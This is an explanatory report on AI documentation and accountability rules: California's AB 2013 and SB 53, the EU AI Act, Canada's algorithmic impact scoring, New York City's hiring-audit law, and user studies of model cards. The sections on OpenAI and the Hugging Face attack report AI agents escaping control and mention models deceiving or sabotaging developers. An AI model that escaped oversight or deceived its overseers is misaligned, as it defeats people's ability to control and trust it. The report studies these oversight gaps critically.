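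The other companies' filings make the complaint about trade secrets look exaggerated, since a competitor could learn very little from "trillions of tokens". But if California rejected such answers and demanded the names of datasets, xAI's argument would become stronger and the law would probably be harder to defend. So far, developers have behaved as if vague answers satisfy the law.

### What the EU requires

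The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model. They must give it to the European Commission's AI Office or to national regulators on request. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to a smaller set of information about what it can do and where it fails. The public gets only a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence must still publish the summary but are mostly exempt from the other two duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

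In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which marks who is entitled to each item. For example, regulators and companies that build products with the model can both see its intended uses, but only regulators can ask how much energy training took.

The form has better readers than most AI documents, because a company building on a model has a practical reason to learn its limits and can choose a different one. Regulators may never ask for the part meant for them. The developer still has to keep that part ready, and preparing it could affect the writer even if nobody reads it. But regulators who don't ask for it won't notice if the answers lack detail or are out of date.

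For the most powerful models, developers that follow the Code also send the AI Office a safety report by the time of release. This gives a specialised reader information earlier than a public card does, though developers don't need the office's approval to launch.

The Commission's template for the public summary requires more than AB 2013 does. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) describes the summary as an overview of where the data came from, with a list of the main collections and an explanation of other sources. Developers must name large public datasets, and most must also list the top tenth of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Unlike a phrase such as "publicly available sources", this list would let a newspaper look for its own website, though the owner of a small blog would probably still learn nothing from it.

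These summaries will take time to accumulate. Developers have until August 2027 to write them for models that were on the market before August 2025, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

High-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, have separate documentation rules. According to Lucaj and colleagues, the required contents include the system's purpose, design, data, tests, performance, risk management and plans for monitoring it after sale. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The bank in the loan example therefore can't yet rely on these rules.

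Lucaj and colleagues wrote templates for this documentation and revised them after feedback from engineers, lawyers, managers and product staff. They recommend keeping every version as a permanent record that nobody can alter. This would make it easy to spot last year's test results copied into this year's file. They tried the templates on a dataset of skin tones, a model that outlines people in photos and a safety system for construction sites. The trials suggest that teams can fill in the templates, but weren't designed to test whether doing so leads to better systems.

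### Claims that OpenAI broke its own rules

SB 53 lets outsiders check a company simply by comparing its framework with its system cards. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has done this repeatedly with OpenAI.

The Midas Project's first SB 53 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was its first launch treated as "High" for cybersecurity and that it was activating the associated safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main risk policy, also required protections against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put these in place.

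OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also said it had no definitive way to measure how long the model could work alone, so it relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement.

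Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if OpenAI had always intended its reading, the episode shows a weakness in the law. A company that writes its own rules also has the best claim to know what they mean, and OpenAI published its narrower reading along with the model the rule was supposed to govern. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

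Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for large-scale use inside the company.

The Midas Project's September complaint left less room for interpretation. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found none of the 12 promised ratings in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

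OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices meet regulatory requirements. But according to the Midas Project, OpenAI doesn't assess loss of control under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also didn't explain in its reply why it had left out the tiers it had promised.

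This looks much like the symbolic compliance that Edelman describes, with one document for the regulator and another that guides the company's decisions. OpenAI took the risks seriously in other ways, delaying parts of Astra's development and limiting access to the model. The missing tiers therefore suggest that the framework written for the law had little to do with OpenAI's safety work, not that OpenAI skipped that work.

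The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies are writing the standards others judge them by. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, considers SB 53 easy to obey for the same reason. Still, his group could make the September complaint only because the law had required OpenAI to publish a framework.

### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

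The most serious AI incident since SB 53 took effect, the July attack on Hugging Face, did not trigger the law's reporting rule. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California officials said the attack fell below the threshold. Developers must report most kinds of incident only if there is a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to produce that behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

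Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, as the department announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

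Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, according to the title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its AI agents had escaped. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

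If the state wins the part of its case about documents, a company's published description of its safeguards could count against it whenever its practice falls short of that description, whether or not SB 53 required the description.

During the investigation, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state says it couldn't get this information from published documents. It complains that OpenAI otherwise answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. This is only the state's account, but it suggests that a regulator can learn little about a company from what the company chooses to publish.

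None of the Midas Project's complaints is known to have led to an SB 53 penalty. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires may make the state better at checking technical claims.

### Whether liability makes documents vaguer or truer

A precise statement is easier to disprove than a vague one, so a company that can be sued over its documents has a reason to write vaguely. Legal advice on AB 2013 is also cautious. In *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, Crowell & Moring tells clients to prepare their disclosure "under privilege", which means working with lawyers so that opponents in court generally can't demand the drafts. Goodwin (2026) describes how hard it is to comply with the law without revealing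 trade secrets.

The same advice gives a reason to think liability improves what companies do. Crowell & Moring wants clients to use the first draft to check whether their current procedures are good enough. While writing this draft, which readers would never see, a company might find that it has no record of where a dataset came from and start keeping one.

Liability can also discourage lies. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report violations, provided their job involves handling the risk of critical incidents. Those employees know which tests the company ran, so they could expose a developer that invents a result. The good-faith exemption should help too, because it protects developers from fines for honest and reasonable estimates that turn out to be wrong.

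The training-data filings are vague, probably because AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary and companies supplied one. Fear of AB 2013 can't be the main reason, since the law has no fine, but liability under other laws may have contributed. Authors and publishers are suing AI companies over training data, and a developer that named a pirated collection of books would be giving them evidence.

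System cards cover subjects on which SB 53 imposes fines, yet the cards from September 2026 were detailed and included embarrassing results. This is evidence that liability doesn't always produce vague documents. But it isn't good evidence that liability made the cards more truthful, because developers were already publishing long cards with unwelcome findings before 2026.

OpenAI's missing risk tiers may influence what companies write next. If OpenAI had promised only to consider loss of control, the Midas Project would have had no broken promise to count. Other developers could conclude that they should keep their promises or make fewer of them, and SB 53 allows both. The law requires a large developer's framework to address ten subjects but sets no minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California is making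 as it puts the law into practice.

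## Canada's impact assessment and New York City's bias-audit law

The laws in California and the EU apply mainly to companies that build AI models, but two older rules cover organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. A 2019 directive requires Canadian federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for each such system. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring tools to publish an outside bias audit.

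Both rules require more than a description. In Canada, an agency's answers to the assessment produce a score that determines what else the agency has to do. In New York, someone independent of the employer has to calculate the audit figures. But Canadian agencies score their own systems, and New York employers decide whether their tools need an audit.

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's assessment is a questionnaire with points for each answer, unlike the environmental assessments that inspired it. The May 2026 version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps an agency takes to reduce that risk.

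| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation questions | 41 | 77 |

The arithmetic has four steps:

1. Add up the points for the risk questions. This is the raw impact score, out of 169.
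2. Add up the points for the mitigation questions, out of 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of the maximum, which means 62 points or more, take 15 per cent off the raw score. Otherwise, leave the raw score alone.
4. Turn the result into a percentage of 169. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose an agency plans to use software to screen applications for disability benefits. It scores 13 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 6 for the decision, 30 for impact and 28 for data, which makes a raw score of 95. It has 60 mitigation points, two short of the credit. All these numbers are invented. The result is Level III:

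95 ÷ 169 = 56 per cent

Before submitting the form, somebody changes one answer. The team had said it had no documented process for testing its data for bias, and now it says it has one. If that answer is worth two points, the mitigation score rises to 62 and the system drops to Level II:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75

80.75 ÷ 169 = 48 per cent

The new process may be real and useful, but its two points lowered the score by more than 14, while the previous 60 points had not lowered it at all. An agency just below the threshold therefore has a strong reason to find another point or two, and an agency that has reached it gets no further credit for doing more. The credit changes the impact level only for systems that score a little above a boundary. With a raw score of 60 per cent, the benefits system would have stayed at Level III even with the credit.

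### What each level requires

These are some of the duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since revised:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
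| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the senior official who runs a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. Level III and Level IV systems cannot go ahead without their approval.

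In the invented example, changing one answer removes this requirement. The agency also no longer needs a person to make the final decision on each application, and it can replace training courses with written documentation. It still needs an expert review, which gives someone a chance to notice that the bias-testing process exists only on the form. However, the expert can be a contractor, and the agency can skip this review if it publishes the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

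Some duties apply at every level, such as consulting the agency's lawyers early, testing the system for unfair bias before launch and telling people how to challenge a decision. But a low score removes most of the duties that involve someone outside the project.

### Unknown answers and missing reviewers

The Secretariat tells teams to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an agency gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions, not knowing about a risk makes the system look safer.

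Suppose another version of the benefits system has a raw score of 88 and no mitigation credit, which puts it at 52 per cent and Level III. Four of the 88 points come from a question about how a vendor collected the training data. If the vendor won't explain, the team answers "unknown", which gets the lowest score. The raw score then falls to 84, just under 50 per cent, and the system moves to Level II.

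This matters most when an agency buys poorly documented software. A blank model card could lower the risk score, when it should make the buyer more careful. Giving unknown risks the highest score would fix this and give agencies a reason to demand answers from vendors before signing a contract.

World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out that Canada's process relies on self-assessment by the project team. However, the Secretariat recommends a team with varied expertise, privacy officials should see the assessment before publication, and the Secretariat's technology office oversees compliance with the Directive. Agencies must also provide evidence for their answers on request.

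According to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, expert review is compulsory only once a system has scored Level II or above. A system wrongly scored at Level I therefore doesn't get the review most likely to catch the mistake. Someone outside the project could rescore a random sample of Level I assessments to show how often this happens.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps sort employment insurance work is 20 pages long and gives a raw score of 30. That is about 18 per cent on the 2026 scale, which puts the system at Level I, where it needs no expert review or public notice. Its mitigation score of 29 is far below the threshold for credit, but the system would have been at Level I even with no safeguards.

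Level I may well be right for software that sorts work and doesn't decide claims, but the order in which staff handle claims can matter a lot to someone waiting for money, so a second opinion on the level would be useful.

### Whether the assessments change anything

The assessment is better timed than most AI documents. Agencies should complete it at the start of the design phase, when the system is still easy to change, and again before the system goes into production. A team whose system was rated Level III at the design stage could drop a sensitive data source, plan for staff to make the final decisions, or abandon the project.

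An agency could also revise its answers until the impact level fell. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had changed the system or only its answers, because agencies publish only the second assessment, as the final result. If they published both, readers could see which answers had changed and ask whether the system had changed too.

Agencies may have published results late. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of release among the Directive's challenges, along with peer review and periodic review. The 2023 text requires agencies to release the final results before a system goes into production, but this requirement isn't evidence of how many agencies comply.

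There is much less evidence on results. Agencies publish their assessments on the Open Government Portal, so anyone can count them, but the count is of little use unless we know how many systems should have one. Canada's separate register of government AI systems could help establish that number if someone removed the systems that don't affect decisions about people. Studies of how fully agencies answer the assessment questions are hard to find, as are documented cases of an assessment changing or stopping a system.

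The assessment may have stopped some projects without leaving a public record. If a team abandoned a project after seeing a Level IV score at the design stage, it probably would not have published the assessment. To find such cases, researchers would have to ask agencies for their design-stage scores and the projects they dropped. Until someone does, the strongest argument for Canada's form is its design, since the answers trigger real duties and the form is required early enough to affect decisions about a project.

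### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks applicants. Employers that use such a tool must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation.

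The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose it advances 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's:

0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72

Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. It isn't proof, and a higher ratio doesn't prove that a tool is fair. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so this employer could publish a ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

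Under the city's rules, these duties apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Under New York City's law, two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. If the first bases 40 per cent of its decision on the software's score, 35 per cent on an interview and 25 per cent on work experience, it needs an audit because the score has the most weight. If the second gives the interview 40 per cent and the score 35 per cent, it doesn't need one, provided it never uses the score to overrule other conclusions. The software could reject the same people for the same reasons at both employers, and an applicant would have no way of knowing which employer the law covered.

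### What researchers found at 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law by searching for the documents as a job seeker might. They drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, along with major internship providers. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

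| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The search could have missed some notices, because employers may send them privately to applicants and the students didn't apply. The researchers checked the students' findings and worked with Consumer Reports to contact the employers, which turned up two more audits. The sample leans towards employers that hire graduates into professional jobs, so results for warehouse or restaurant hiring could differ.

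The data don't show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. If no audit can be found online, the employer may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It could also have an audit that is hard to find on its website or that it has deliberately kept private. Some of these explanations are lawful and others aren't, and an outsider can't tell which one applies.

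Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that have complied but not those that haven't, because they don't know how many employers the law covers. The term describes what the public knows, so it doesn't excuse any particular employer. Researchers can count missing model cards on Hugging Face because every model there could have one.

The employers' replies show that publication depends heavily on their own judgement about whether the law applies. Of the 26 that responded, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Some employers that did publish audits were unsure whether they had to. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it believed its tool wasn't covered. So a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, and some employers may publish one without being required to.

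One company replied that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs, to comply with the law. This is a rare example of a documentation requirement changing a decision, and it happened without anyone reading a document. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools. Human reviewers may have been more biased than the software, and the law doesn't require employers to publish human reviewers' selection rates.

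### Job seekers and flattering audits

The law's supporters hoped that job seekers would use the audits to decide where to apply. The students had training, instructions and half an hour per employer, but still found the search slow and frustrating. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Of the documents they flagged as possible audits, only 31 per cent were audits. The rest included diversity reports and privacy notices.

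The audits were also hard to use. The 18 employers had 13 different reports, because some posted the same report as their software vendor. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained its results well enough to help an applicant decide what to do. They were mostly tables of selection rates and impact ratios, and the law doesn't require an explanation that a lower ratio means a bigger gap. Applicants who object to a tool can ask for an alternative, but employers don't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

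Of the 386 impact ratios in those tables, only nine were below 0.8, the four-fifths line. Auditors in interviews cited by Wright and colleagues said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that line, though the tools in the tables may be fairer. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the study began, one employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8. It may have stopped using the tool, and it didn't reply to the researchers.

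Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.72 would give plaintiffs evidence. A careful lawyer might well advise an employer to risk the fine, and the published audits would then be mostly the good ones.

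Auditors can also leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, because ratios based on a few people are unreliable. Leaving them out is statistically sound, but it makes an audit least informative about the people an employer rarely sees. These exclusions removed 20 per cent of the ratios in the reports, mostly for Indigenous groups.

More audits appeared later. Metaxa (2025) and co-authors analysed all 116 they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and reported that the audits were very hard to locate and their results very hard to extract. The city has no central repository, so even specialists have to search employer by employer.

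### The state's review of enforcement

A document can be missing for many reasons, so someone with legal powers has to ask the employer why. In New York City, that is the job of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, called the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective".

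The department relied mainly on complaints, and the system for receiving them barely worked. When state auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test questions about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even with a working helpline, few applicants would know they had something to report, since they can't see how an employer weighs a tool's score.

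The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with, for example, the quality of the audits, their data and methods, and the independence of the auditors. These were not confirmed violations. In its review, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped it judge the statistics.

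The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. Few job seekers seem to have used the bias audits, but researchers collected them, and the regulator used that work as its starting point. But every company on the lists had published something, so the review couldn't find any employer that had ignored the law completely.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because a department that misses most calls and checks only companies with published audits would see little evidence however common non-compliance was.

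Timko and Schmidt report that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included clearer instructions for complaints, better staff training, and interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools. The department refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

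The department's refusal to look for violations matters most. Wright and colleagues understood that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the department could ask employers with large New York workforces whether they use hiring tools and how much weight they give the scores. The answers would begin to show which employers may lawfully post nothing and which are breaking the law.

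### New leadership in 2026

The department has become more aggressive since then. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, says his department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The note advises companies to list their AI tools, including those used for hiring.

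The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine has also said he wants to use existing laws to regulate AI, and that he appeared at a City Council hearing on the subject in October. It isn't yet clear how much he will focus on Local Law 144. His early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decisions in general, and law firms have a commercial interest in telling clients that a crackdown is coming. A public case against an employer that had posted no audit would be a better sign of enforcement, because the department would have to establish that the law applied.

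Tougher enforcement could expose audits that employers have hidden and might make ignoring the law more expensive than complying. It couldn't do much about an employer that really did give its software slightly less weight than its interviews, because that employer would be following the law.

### Which judgement to leave to the organisation

Canada makes it harder for organisations to avoid the document altogether. Its Directive covers any system used to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, including systems that only assist a person's judgement. The disability benefits agency couldn't avoid the assessment by arguing that caseworkers gave their own notes more weight than the software's score. Anyone who knew about the software and couldn't find an assessment would have good reason to suspect a breach.

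New York's way of producing the contents is more reliable than Canada's, at least for employers that accept they need an audit. An impact ratio is calculated from counts of real people, so it is harder to improve by rewording an answer than Canada's score is. The auditor also can't have a financial stake in the result. But the employer hires the auditor, and the employer can use data pooled from several employers if it contributes its own, so the published ratio may not show how the tool treats that employer's applicants.

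The consequences of an unfavourable result also differ. In Canada, a high score creates more work for the agency, and at the top two levels a senior official or a committee of ministers can refuse permission. In New York, a low impact ratio has no consequences under Local Law 144, but it may lead to a lawsuit under another law. In both places an unfavourable result is bad for the organisation, which has some control over whether that result appears.

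Wright and colleagues propose reducing some of that control by covering any tool that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer gives it. They also suggest a common format and a single public repository. These changes would make a missing audit much easier to identify as a breach and let researchers track results over time.

Canada already has the broad definition and the public portal, so it would gain more from New York's outside auditor, particularly for answers that put a system just below a boundary. An auditor checking the benefits agency's form would only need to ask whether the bias-testing process existed and whether anyone had used it. If not, the mitigation score would fall back to 60, and the deputy head would have to approve the system before it screened any applications.

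## Studies of people writing and using AI documentation

Researchers can watch people work and ask them questions to learn more about what writers noticed but left out of a document, and what readers did after opening it. Both are hard to tell from the finished document. These studies are small, mostly with 8 to 30 participants, who usually spent about an hour on an invented task. But two of the studies randomly assigned people to work with or without a document or tool, so more careful participants couldn't choose their group.

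### Whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops. The client wanted to use it to spot repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Each engineer received 171 sample photos, in which about 89 per cent of the faces appeared to be white and 71 per cent male. A system trained on such photos could easily mistake customers from the underrepresented groups for thieves.

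Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also got a datasheet stating that the photos came from a heavily white and male source and that the people in them had not necessarily consented. The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes. Boyd then asked general questions about their plans and, only at the end, whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without one |
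|---|---|---|
| While working, without prompting | 7 | 4 |
| During the general questions | 1 | 3 |
| When asked about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The difference is promising, but it could be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between seven out of 11 and four out of 12 would still appear about 22 per cent of the time. Only four of the seven were looking at the datasheet when they first raised a concern. Boyd also ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. That probably made both groups more alert than usual.

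Ten of the 11 engineers read at least part of the datasheet, which surprised Boyd, who had worried that nobody would. The one who didn't was also the only participant who never mentioned an ethical issue. These results may not generalize, because people behave differently when a researcher is watching, and this datasheet described the dataset's flaws much more openly than most dataset cards on Hugging Face do.

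All 12 engineers without a datasheet could name an ethical issue by the end of the interview. Most of them apparently knew about such problems but hadn't treated them as part of their job. Boyd therefore suggests that just asking about ethics during development could help a lot, but warns that people might get used to answering "no" if asked at every meeting.

Two of the engineers read the same document differently. One hurried through it, joking that most of it didn't matter for the task, until they read that nobody had analysed how using the photos might affect the people in them. "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," they said. The other took the existence of a datasheet as a sign that somebody had probably already discussed the concerns, but kept reading critically. A busier engineer might have stopped at the datasheet's existence, much as Edelman's judges stopped at the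 existence of an anti-harassment policy.

The experiment provides much less evidence about what people do after noticing a problem. Many participants worried about privacy and consent, but only two considered doing anything about it. All four people who considered replacing the photos had a datasheet, while one engineer without a datasheet thought about stopping the project. Two people considered darkening the skin in the existing photos, and one of them dropped the idea after realising that facial features differ too. Nobody had to build the system or defend a delay to a manager, so we don't know which of these plans would have been carried out in a real company.

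### What eight developers kept off their cards

Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) asked eight developers from academic research labs to write model cards, whereas Boyd's engineers read a document someone else had written. Each developer imagined building a system to score either loan applicants or university applicants, and thought aloud while filling in the card. The paper, *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, extends work they first published in 2022.

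Nunes and colleagues identified about 140 ethical remarks by the developers, only 31 of them in writing. Some gap is to be expected, because people talk through ideas that they later drop. But even the developers' conclusions often didn't reach the card, where Nunes and colleagues had expected to find them. Developers mentioned unwanted consequences 14 times in speech and twice in writing. In writing, no developer considered who would be affected or called a design choice unethical.

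One developer decided to ask loan applicants for their address and admitted aloud that this was "a little unethical". On the card, he wrote that the model might pick up a misleading link between address and income, but he left out his ethical doubts. Another developer said she had removed age from one section because using it didn't seem fair, but age stayed on the card's list of variables, with no mention of a problem.

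When the researchers asked afterwards, all eight developers said they hadn't left out anything relevant. They may have felt that the card had no suitable place for such remarks, or been reluctant to commit themselves in writing. If they were reluctant, companies should expect more reluctance about real models, which carry a risk of lawsuits that the study's imaginary loan model did not.

The most common written point was that a person should make the final decision or at least supervise the system. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the problem to whoever uses the system.

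Mitchell and colleagues hoped that thinking about ethics while writing a card would be worthwhile even when it produced no precise solution. The developers clearly did some thinking, but the study had no comparison group working without a model card, and the researchers had given everyone a summary of bioethical principles beforehand, so the card may not have prompted that thinking. Even if the developers benefited from their reflections, a bank that received the finished card would have learned very little about what those reflections were.

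### A tool that prompts writers

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) scored existing documentation for 132 models and then tested a way to improve such documentation. They took 50 of the documents from Hugging Face, 28 from companies and 54 from the code-sharing site GitHub, including 30 that were not presented as model cards.

The researchers originally wanted to rate how well each document described its model, but raters disagreed too often, so the researchers switched to 22 yes-or-no questions about whether the information was there. Completeness rates are probably popular because it's much easier to agree on whether a paragraph exists than on whether it's good.

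For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents contained the relevant information. Only 32 per cent covered situations in which people shouldn't use the model, and 35 per cent discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10 per cent described how the developers had dealt with ethical problems, and a similar share backed the discussion with measurements.

Hugging Face's cards contained about as much information as the GitHub files that didn't mention model cards, so calling a file a "model card" seems to do little by itself to make it more informative. Cards from companies and from GitHub developers who had chosen the format contained more information, but those developers may have already cared more about documentation.

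Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. A panel next to the code lists the sections of a model card, with a description of each and links to good examples. The writer can link a section to the code it describes, and DocML warns about empty sections before the writer exports the card.

To test it, they randomly divided 16 people into two groups of eight, one with DocML and one without. Everyone received a notebook and a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places, including the model's settings. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card again.

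| | With DocML | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Planted errors that the group fixed | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The tool may have led people to write about ethics, but the numbers are tiny. If three of the 16 people would have done so anyway, random assignment would put all three in the same group one time in five. Two of the three who wrote about ethics noted that the model used race and ethnicity. Readers would want to know that, but noting it falls far short of deciding whether the model should use them.

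People typically fixed one of the three planted errors, with or without DocML. So a prompt to fill in empty sections can make a card fuller without making the existing text more accurate. DocML did help people avoid conflicts between the card and the notebook, because it keeps the card's text in the notebook. Six of the eight people without it corrected the card but left conflicting notes in the notebook, compared with two of those who had it.

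The test put DocML at a disadvantage in some ways, since its users had to learn a new tool under time pressure. It also couldn't measure how well the tool reminds people about documentation in ordinary work, because Bhat and colleagues had just told both groups about model cards. They would have preferred to watch developers for longer but thought too few people used model cards to do so.

### The hardest section to write

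*Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) presents a new template for Hugging Face and a survey of people who write and read model cards. Respondents picked "Bias, Risks and Limitations" as the longest or most challenging section to write. According to Hugging Face, it also ranked second in the order in which people write the sections and second among the sections readers look at first.

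People reported these habits themselves, and their accounts are hard to reconcile with the scarcity of limitations sections on the Hub. Either most developers stop before writing a second section, or the survey attracted unusually conscientious ones. Readers may also say they look at the risks early because it sounds responsible.

The difficulty is plausible, because the section requires knowledge that one person seldom has. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* assigns the work to three roles: a developer, a project organiser, and a "sociotechnic", who understands how technology and society affect each other and might be a lawyer, an ethicist or a sociologist. One person can fill more than one role, but a hobbyist working alone has to fill all three.

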